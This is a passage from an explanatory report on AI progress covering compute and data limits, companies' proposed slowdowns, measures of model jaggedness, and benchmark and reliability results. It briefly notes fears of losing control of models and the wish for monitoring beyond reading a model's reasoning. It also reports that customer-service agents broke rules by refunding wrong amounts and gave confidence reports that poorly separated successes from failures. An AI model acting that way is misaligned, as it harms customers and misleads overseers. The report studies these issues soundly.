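Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) judged that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 2,000 times the level most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. The tightest limits were electricity and the supply of advanced chips. A single site might have between one and five gigawatts by 2030, the output of roughly one to five large nuclear reactors. These estimates are two years old, but they suggest physical limits leave considerable room for larger training runs. Companies also need chips for experiments and for answering users, so a developer can run out of chips long before it reaches the largest possible training run.

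Lack of money may slow progress before physical limits do. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate a single run would cost about $14 billion in 2030 and more than $1 trillion in 2035, which no company could pay. For now investors are still willing to fund AI companies. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November 2026, the largest on record.

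Text is another limit. Under the 2022 scaling law, the amount of text a run needs grows roughly with the square root of its computing power. A run with 10,000 times Chinchilla's computing power would need about 100 times as much text, or 140 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train on the same text more than once, or have models write more. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers instead of new text, so the shortage shifts to those tasks.

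### Slowing on purpose

In 2026 several companies' leaders proposed slowing down, mainly because they feared losing control of their models. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki said in September that companies could not safely keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". In November Pachocki proposed limits based partly on loss, the first of which would be tied to a specific milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

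Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further on 30 November, calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

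Amodei rejects a complete pause but wants limits on AI improving AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including independent testing and speed limits on self-improvement. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic has also acted on its own, delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. If time horizons double every four months and nothing makes up for the delay, six weeks would leave the horizon at any given date about a fifth shorter than otherwise.

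Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this delay hopelessly small. Even across six generations of models, the delays would add up to only twelve weeks.

A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, which is why OpenAI wants common rules. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". A partial pause may not slow the company much. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra models after tests of their hacking ability, and the chips assigned to them fell by about 59 percent in a week. Chips assigned to other models rose by about 17 percent, which offset most of the reduction, according to Help Net Security.

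Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not learn from American models. It argues that restricting computing power would shrink the lead less than people expect, because each step in ability takes many times more computing power. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, halving it sets the company back only six months.

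### Progress that users don't see

Companies can also keep developing AI but release less of it. Elon Musk expects companies to continue their research but withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. ChinaTalk does not consider such delays a slowdown in AI, since the models inside the companies keep improving.

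A constant delay would not change the speed of progress that users see. If every model came out six months after the company finished it, the public would be six months behind but would see the same rate of improvement. Users see a different speed only while the delay is changing. Suppose horizons double every four months inside a company, and over one year the delay grows from two months to six. The horizon of the internal models becomes eight times longer, but the horizon of the public models becomes only four times longer, because they advance by just eight months' worth of progress. If the company later cut the delay back to two months, users would see a sudden jump even though research had not sped up.

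## On which tasks are chatbots ahead of people, and on which behind?

Each measure of progress so far has combined many tasks into one figure, which can rise quickly while some of the tasks hardly improve. This hides a model's jaggedness. A model is jagged when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs sharply from the human one, so that a task's difficulty for a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for the model. People are uneven too, and a good chess player may be unable to sing. But jaggedness is measured against people, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as ours would count as smooth. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept". Before the term was in use, the roboticist Hans Moravec remarked in 1988 that computers need little calculation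 for high-level reasoning but a great deal for basic perception.

### The consultants

The word comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School and his colleagues gave 758 of the firm's consultants tasks like their usual work. Some worked unaided, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and brief training in using it. About half the consultants did 18 small tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as thinking up a product for a neglected market and writing the press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders scored about 40 percent higher. The weaker consultants gained the most.

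The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with staff. Details in the interviews changed the answer that the spreadsheet seemed to give. About 84 percent of the consultants without GPT-4 got it right, and those with it were 19 percentage points less likely to.

Dell'Acqua and his colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" between the tasks AI does well and those it does badly. Tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides, and the consultants could not tell which side a task was on. The researchers deliberately designed the second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong and people would get it right. The 19 points therefore measure the harm from trusting a chatbot on a task like this, not how common such tasks are. GPT-4 is also long obsolete, and a current model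 might well interpret the interviews correctly.

"Jagged" described the boundary between tasks until 2024, when Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe the model itself. Most people now use the word in his sense.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure it. They express the model's score on each task in human standard deviations, the usual unit of spread:

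*z* = (*x* − μ)/σ

Here *x* is the model's score, μ (mu) is the human average and σ (sigma) is the human standard deviation. A *z* of 0 means the model matches the average person, and a *z* of 1 means it beats about 84 percent of people if human scores follow a bell curve. To stop one freakishly high result from swamping the rest, they cap *z* at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of the model's own *z*-scores:

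*J* = √( (1/*N*) × Σ(*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² )

*N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the *z*-scores. A model that is equally far above people, or equally far below, on every task has a *J* of 0.

Their worked example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

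| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's two *z*-scores average 0.49, and each lies 1.50 from that average, so *J* is 1.50. With only two tasks, *J* is always half the distance between the scores. Gemini 3 Pro's *z*-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, so its *J* is 0.91. It is smoother because it improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 1.5 standard deviations on the puzzles but only 0.3 in mathematics, where the earlier model was already strong.

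Two tasks are too few to establish that Google's models are getting smoother in general, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. *J* also depends on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics average comes from contestants, whom the paper treats as experts, and the puzzle average from a broader group. Most adults would get almost no AIME questions right, so compared with them both models would reach the cap of 3 in mathematics. *J* would still fall, from 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, but its level would be different.

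Ceilings distort the index in both directions. A flawless model would have a *z* of 2.50 on AIME but only 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because people score higher on the ARC puzzles, which leaves less room above them. Its *J* would be 0.47, so it would look somewhat jagged despite being perfect on both tests. Capping *z* at 3 has the opposite effect. A model four standard deviations above people at one task and forty above at another would have a *z* of 3 on each and a *J* of 0. As models pass people on more tests, the cap will tend to make them look smoother than they are.

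*J* also doesn't show whether a model's weaker scores are above or below the human average. A model with *z*-scores of +3 and +1 on two tasks has a *J* of 1, and so does a model with scores of 0 and −2. The first is better than the average person at both tasks, while the second is far worse at one of them. Someone deciding which tasks to give a chatbot needs each task's *z*-score and baseline.

### Task by task

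The table compares people and models on seven tests. Some of the later scores come from models that are no longer the newest, because companies stop reporting a test once their models all score about the same on it.

| Task | People | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 81% (subject experts) | 39% (GPT-4, 2023) | about 94% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
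| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.2 of 15 (contestants) | 13.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 14.25 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 64% (average) | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 98.5% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| Passing as human in a short chat | 50% would be a tie | 21% (GPT-4o) | 73% (GPT-4.5, 2025) |
| Reading a clock with hands | about 90% | 13% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025) | 50% (best model, spring 2026) |
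| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 72% (students) | 12% (best model, 2024) | 75% (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up) | about 48% (average tester) | under 1% (March 2026) | 81% (Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026) |

In science and mathematics, the models' lead has grown until the tests can no longer measure it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of problems written by mathematicians. Tier 4 has no human baseline, and the closest comparison is a contest that Epoch AI held in 2025 on easier FrontierMath problems. Eight teams of mathematicians and students had four and a half hours and internet access, and the average team solved about 19 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22 percent, more than the average team but less than the share of problems that at least one team solved.

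The 98 percent is also a best case. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort", meaning that OpenAI ran each test at several settings for how long the model reasons and published the highest result. This gives the model an advantage over a person who takes the test once. The lead in mathematics hardly depends on this, since models have now proved results that every mathematician who tried had failed to prove.

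In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran it in 2025 with five-minute chats in which each judge talked to both at once. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knows internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without that instruction, they picked it 36 percent of the time. The result shows that a model can imitate casual talk for five minutes, which is a different skill from answering questions well. A chatbot that answered every question correctly in perfect paragraphs would fail the test because judges would recognize it as a machine.

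The pattern is reversed for reading clocks, which people find easy but models have done very badly at. On ClockBench, a 2025 test of telling the time from pictures of clock faces, people got about nine in ten right and the best model about one in eight. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best model at 50 percent, so the gap had roughly halved within a year. Several generations of models have come out since, and some have probably narrowed the gap further.

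The same edition of the AI Index reported that the best agents scored about 66 percent on OSWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates an ordinary desktop computer, for instance to edit a spreadsheet or change a setting. OpenAI had by then reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4, just above the 72 percent that computer science students scored as the human baseline. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as the leading model at computer use. Most OSWorld tasks take a person only a couple of minutes, though, and the much shorter time horizons that METR found for visual computer use suggest that models fall behind again as such tasks get longer. The students also failed more than a quarter of the tasks, often because they didn't know the software, so a model can match them and still be worse than an office worker who uses the same program every day.

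The models improved on all seven rows and are now ahead of the people in the second column on six. People are still ahead mostly in the kind of perception needed in the coffee mug example, work with physical objects, and some kinds of learning and self-knowledge.

### Learning a new game

Untrained people solved all 135 puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. The best model at launch in March 2026 scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

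That comparison was less lopsided than it sounds. The benchmark rewards economy, and its score for each level is

score = (human moves / model moves)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 20 moves, a model that needs 40 gets 25 percent and a model that needs 200 gets 1 percent. Playing faster than the baseline earns nothing extra, and later levels count for more. Most people would not score 100 percent on this scale either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of human players that the average tester scored 48 percent, which is what someone would get by taking 1.44 times the baseline number of moves on every level. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the formula makes one plausible.

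Accounts of the baseline differ. The Decoder described it at the launch as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, describes a considerably easier mark to beat, the median number of moves among those who finished the level in tests on about 500 members of the public.

Scores rose quickly over the summer. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July and that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent two weeks later, solving five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. In September GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

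The two figures for Astra come from running the same model with different software. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries only its written notes from one move to the next, so it has to work out much of the game again each time. The other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses the developer's own tools to keep the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarise a long game instead of cutting off its beginning. This memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7 percent without the adapter at the highest setting.

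*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives more recent scores in the standard set-up: 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100 percent with the adapter. Scores in the page's single column jump from 7.8 to nearly 100 percent between July and September, but part of that jump is due to the change of set-up. OpenAI found that the same two features roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

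The adapter seems fairer for comparing chatbots with people, because human players don't forget their reasoning after each move, and people who use these chatbots get the version with the memory. ARC Prize prefers the standard set-up for comparing one company's model with another's, and also thinks that a truly general AI should manage without help. Astra's adapter holds no knowledge of any game, and ARC Prize measured the 99.9 percent on games it does not publish. By contrast, in an early experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used software that people had tailored to one known game, and scored 97.1 percent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one.

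In ARC Prize's own comparison, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels and about half as many on average. It had written its own compact notation for where things were and what each control did. It was also much more expensive than people. The run with the adapter cost nearly $19,000, or at least $170 a game, since at most 110 of the 135 games are unpublished. ARC Prize paid people about $13 to $18.

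This gap closed within about half a year of the launch. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The next version of its benchmark, due in early 2027, will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

### Getting better with practice

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out a game once. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether a model improves by playing the same game repeatedly, as a new employee improves at a job. The game is Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game played almost entirely with cards. Epoch AI uses a part of the game that takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. A player can achieve up to 21 objectives. Models get the rules and may keep notes between games, and only the last games count toward the score.

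Over 30 playthroughs of a board game, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat, according to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). An expert human scored 20. The models' main trouble was a mechanism called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds in a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight. Random play loses 3.5 and gets about five. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the strongest deck can score twice as much as the weakest. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

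Epoch AI then recruited 15 people at $30 an hour and counted the 13 who stayed. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives. The players were acquaintances of the researchers and some already knew the game, so they are not a sample of ordinary beginners. In September GPT-6 Astra overtook the typical member of this group. Like the best human player, it had found a card that let it avoid most of the travelling and fatigue. Epoch AI reported in October that the model got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by using the card. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page still puts the average performance of frontier models above the median person's, with occasional results matching the best person's.

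A stronger model may score higher simply because it plays better from the start. To measure learning separately, Epoch AI gives some copies of a model ten playthroughs and others only two, then compares their best final scores. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models two or three. Models now learn something from experience by keeping better notes, but the gain is at most about a quarter of the available objectives. Generality Labs, which carried out an outside audit, thought the set-up held the models back, for example by letting their notes fill up with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI left that unchanged because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill. In level of play, models have caught up with a typical player but not quite with the best one.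 The gap in learning has also narrowed, but it is hard to say how far, because a person can't play a game for the first time twice and Epoch AI had to measure human improvement differently.

### Do people cluster and models scatter?

The idea of jaggedness includes the assumption that adults share a minimum level of ability and differ mainly above it. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) appears to confirm this. It covers 15 abilities in four groups: judging one's own thinking, knowledge of oneself, understanding other people, and understanding the situation. Questions range from how sure the test-taker is of an answer to where one character in a story thinks another believes a turnip is hidden. Li, Xu and colleagues tested 18 models, mostly from 2025, and 36 people (12 engineers, 12 doctoral students and 12 secondary-school students). On the 153 questions that the people answered,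 the three human groups differed from one another by an average of 9.44 points per ability, while the models differed by 45.27.

The comparison is unfair because the human figure is the range between three group averages, while the model figure is the range between 18 single models, including small and old ones such as Claude 3 Haiku. Averaging 12 people shrinks random differences by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of 12, and three numbers usually span a narrower range than 18 do. If individual people varied exactly as much as the models, and scores followed a bell curve, the models' range would still be about seven times as wide as the human one. The reported ratio is 4.8, so the figures are compatible with people varying just as much as models. Other data suggest that people vary a lot. On ARC-AGI-1, the human standard deviation is 22.8 points around an average of 64.

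Jaggedness is one model's unevenness across tasks, not the scatter between models. *AwarenessBench* has better evidence of it elsewhere. The best model and the engineers scored almost the same overall, 66.8 and 66.7, but their scores differed on individual abilities. The top model scores beat all three human groups on nine of the 13 abilities that people could sensibly be tested on. The typical model did worst at judging its own thinking and at knowing itself, where even the weakest human group outscored it by 18 and 51 percent respectively. Models with higher overall scores tended to do worse at listing which facts they had used to solve a problem and at giving stable answers to questions about their own preferences. It is reasonable to doubt that the second is an ability, since one of the questions is about a favourite ice cream. The first is more worrying for users, who would like to know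 how a model reached its answer. Nobody has repeated the comparison with people using the models of late 2026, so whether the gap has narrowed is unknown.

### How far a model's strengths move together

A new model that is better at one thing is usually better at others, which limits how jagged the field as a whole can become. Epoch AI found a correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. If scores follow bell curves, a model that beats a rival on a benchmark in one category has about a three in four chance of beating it on a benchmark in another. So someone who picks a chatbot for legal work because it leads in programming will choose the worse one about a quarter of the time.

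A company's priorities seem to affect what its models are good at, as with the Claude models' strength at agent tasks, but models from different companies still have much in common. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated the abilities of six AI systems from more than 19,000 benchmark questions, each labelled for how much memory, planning, social understanding and so on it requires. The estimates varied more between abilities than between companies' model families. Most of the questions were of low or moderate difficulty, so the study provides little evidence about expert work. For everyday tasks, it implies that competing chatbots will often have similar weak spots, and that asking a second chatbot is a poorer check than asking a second person with different training.

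## How often does a chatbot get the same easy question right?

A chatbot can give two different answers to the same question. A person who can count the mugs in a picture can usually do it again an hour later, while a chatbot may succeed the first time and fail the second, even when the picture, question and model are the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the work of checking answers, was the most common concern.

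### Why the answer changes

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the program picks each token partly by chance, using probabilities from the model. Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called the temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "four" a probability of 70 percent and "five" 30 percent. At a temperature of 1, the program writes "five" 30 percent of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 16 percent of the time, and at 0 it always writes "four". One unlucky pick can spoil a long answer, because each later token depends on the text already written.

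Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the temperature at 0 on every model that allowed it, and the models still often solved a task on one run and failed it on another.

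Wording changes the probability of each answer. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are the same request to a person but different tokens to a model. Earlier messages, saved notes about the user, and the company's hidden instructions also affect the answer, so two people who type the same question may be giving the chatbot quite different inputs.

### Right once or right every time

Researchers use two measures of repeated attempts. If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly, and each of *k* attempts is independent of the others, then

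pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. A model that is right 97 percent of the time will get all four wrong about once in 1.2 million sets, so its pass@4 is almost 100 percent. Its pass^4 is 88.5 percent, and its chance of getting sixteen correct answers in a row is 61 percent.

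| Right on one attempt | At least one of four right | All four right | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 97% | over 99.99% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| 99.9% | over 99.99% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

Pass@*k* is the fairer measure when a computer can check the results. A mathematician who wants a proof in Lean can discard a hundred failed attempts because the checker will accept the one that works. Pass^*k* matters to someone who acts on each answer without checking it.

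The formulas assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is rarely true of real questions. Both chatbots in the earlier example average 90 percent, but pass^4 is 90 percent for the one that always fails the same questions and 66 percent for the one that fails at random. Comparing a real chatbot's measured pass^*k* with *p*^*k* therefore shows which of the two it resembles more.

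### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam*, the test with the coffee mugs, on 24 November 2026 to measure pass^*k* on easy questions. The name is a play on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert questions. To find out where models go wrong, Kelly and colleagues collected social-media posts about elementary mistakes, public lists of failures and school-level reasoning exams. They sorted 500 trial prompts into 23 skills, such as basic arithmetic, following formatting instructions and counting objects.

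They then wrote new questions that each tested a single skill. A question had to be easy to explain and solvable by common sense, at least one of five models from spring 2026 had to fail it in four attempts, and the failure had to look absurd. This left 321 questions, 136 of which became seeds for the finished exam. Each seed belongs to a family with three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, for a total of 544 prompts covering 20 skills. Google keeps 432 of them private so that companies can't train on the answers.

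The researchers tested 18 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other leading developers, including the strongest models and faster, cheaper ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code. The main score, family pass^4, gives credit for a family of four prompts only if the model answers each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for sixteen correct answers in total.

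The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each solved every family at least once. Their average family pass^4 was 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led on both measures, with 97.8 percent on a single attempt and 92.4 percent on family pass^4. Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, was within two points of Astra on a single attempt but scored only 80.5 percent on family pass^4, so it made errors in more than twice as many families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent on family pass^4, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent. With only 136 families, a family pass^4 score like Astra's is uncertain by four or five points either way, so the ranking of models with close scores is unreliable.

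Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers. Faisal reports that misjudging positions, directions or paths in a picture made up 31 percent and miscounting objects another 23 percent. Letting the models reason for longer reduced errors on text and symbols much more than errors on pictures.

### Do the mistakes cluster?

The models' mistakes cluster in a minority of families. Astra is right 97.8 percent of the time, so if its mistakes were independent, it would get sixteen answers in a row right in 70 percent of families. It did so in 92.4 percent. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent, compared with the 61 percent expected from independent mistakes at 97 percent accuracy.

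Astra's mistakes also cluster in a small share of question families. It gets 2.2 percent of answers wrong, an average of 0.35 mistakes per family of sixteen answers. Only 7.6 percent of families contain any mistake, so those families average about 4.6 mistakes each (0.35 divided by 0.076). If mistakes were independent, that average would be about 1.2. The clustering is only partial. If Astra failed some families every time and made no mistakes in the others, its family score would be 97.8 percent, the same as its score on one attempt, instead of 92.4 percent.

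Most easy questions are therefore safer than the simple formula implies, and a few are much riskier. When a set contains a mistake, Astra gets nearly three in ten answers wrong. Two different answers to the same question suggest that it may be one of the risky ones, but two matching answers are less reassuring than they would be if mistakes were independent.

### How the choice of questions affects the scores

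Astra's 2.2 percent is its error rate on questions chosen because they trip models up, not on easy questions in general. The filter was not very strict, since five models made four attempts each and one mistake in those twenty attempts was enough to include a question. Even if every attempt had only a 1 percent chance of going wrong, 18 percent of such questions would have been included. Questions that models find hard would nearly always be included, so they make up a much larger share of the exam than of everyday conversation. The filter may also explain part of the bunching, since it lets in both real weak spots and questions that one model got wrong once by chance.

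The choice of the five models could also affect the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one, GPT-5.5, from OpenAI. If newer models inherit weaknesses from older ones by the same company, the exam favors OpenAI's models. That might explain some of Astra's lead of nearly 19 points over Claude Fable 5.2, but probably not all of it.

### How often do people slip?

Four people answered each seed question independently, and a question stayed in the exam only if at least three of them got it right. According to Faisal, they averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. If that average covers the final questions, more than a third of the seeds had one wrong answer among the four. People evidently don't get perfect scores on easy questions either, and the best models beat their average by about six points.

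The comparison is rough because the human figure covers the seeds, while the models' figures cover all 544 prompts. Removing questions that two or more people missed raises the human score, and filtering for questions that models get wrong lowers the models' scores. Both choices favour the people, who still scored lower. On the other hand, people may pay less attention when answering hundreds of dull questions for a researcher than when solving similar problems in daily life.

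Human scores from a single attempt also don't show how people would do under the strict rule. If each answer had an independent 90.8 percent chance of being right, all sixteen would be right only 21 percent of the time. People would almost certainly do better than that, at least because anyone who sees the same question four times remembers their first answer. A model starts fresh each time it is asked, but getting a fresh answer from a person requires waiting a long time or asking someone else.

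People make some mistakes consistently. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They would probably give the same wrong answer tomorrow, and so would many of their friends. By contrast, people who miscount a row of mugs usually correct themselves on a second look. The main difference between people and models on *Humanity's First Exam* may therefore be which mistakes they make and how easily they can fix them, more than how many they make.

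### Small errors in long tasks

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p* and one failure ruins the result, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *p*^*n*, the same formula as pass^*k*. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right would finish a 20-step task 82 percent of the time and a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time. It would need to be 99.3 percent accurate per step to have an even chance of finishing the 100-step task.

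This calculation often underestimates how reliably agents finish tasks, because they can notice and undo mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those mistakes finishes the 100-step task about 90 percent of the time. Steps also differ in difficulty, so failures cluster in certain tasks, as they do in the exam.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 partly test whether the risk of failure is constant over time. METR estimates that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans 4 hours 49 minutes. If its risk of a fatal mistake were the same in each hour of human-equivalent work, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 93 minutes and 24 percent of the time on ten-hour tasks. METR's estimate for 80 percent success was 27 minutes, and its curve gives the model a 40 percent chance on a ten-hour task. Claude Opus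 4.5 thus did worse than constant risk predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. METR's choice of curve accounts for some of this, but its results for GPT-5 point the same way, since that model succeeded every time on some tasks and never on others of similar length.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured agents' consistency directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to search the web, handle files and combine the results. In τ-bench, an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

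For each task they computed the share of runs that succeeded, *p̂*, and turned it into a consistency score:

consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The score is designed to measure consistency regardless of how good the agent is, so it should be read alongside accuracy.

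Consistency was low for every model, and many agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model knows more ways to reach a solution and takes a different one each time. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely, especially on GAIA.

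They also asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did. On GAIA, though, the newest models were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some were worse. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time can match its average by giving 80 percent for every task, but that doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

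Failures vary in severity as well as frequency. In the customer service tasks, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke rules much less often than older ones and seldom committed serious violations. The researchers kept violations out of the overall reliability score because averaging would give a good score to an agent that is harmless 99 times and disastrous once. They also think an agent needs to be more reliable when no one reviews its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to a programmer who reads every change, but it shouldn't issue refunds alone.

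Results on professional work are also far from perfect. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure for AA-AnalystAgent, a test of answering questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its score on one attempt must therefore lie between 62.5 percent, if it either always or never got each question right, and 91 percent, if every question had the same chance and mistakes were independent. An accountant would want to know where in that range the score lies, because at the lower end Astra gets the same questions wrong every time.

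### What happens when the wording changes

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword every task five ways without changing its meaning, then divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. An agent that scored 80 percent on the originals and 72 percent on the reworded tasks would get 0.9. Many models lost accuracy, some much more than others, and the latest ones generally did only modestly better.

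The agents coped much better with technical trouble than with reworded requests. When the researchers made tools fail 20 percent of the time, or changed the names and date formats in a database, most agents kept nearly all their accuracy. One might expect the reverse, since customers phrasing a request differently is much more common than a broken connection.

The ratio can understate the effect of rewording. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, the ratio is 1, even though twenty results changed. The ratio can also overstate the effect, because GPT-4o may accidentally drop a detail the agent needs when it rewords a task. The family score in *Humanity's First Exam* avoids the first problem, because a gain on one variation can't make up for a loss on another.

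### Is reliability keeping up with peak ability?

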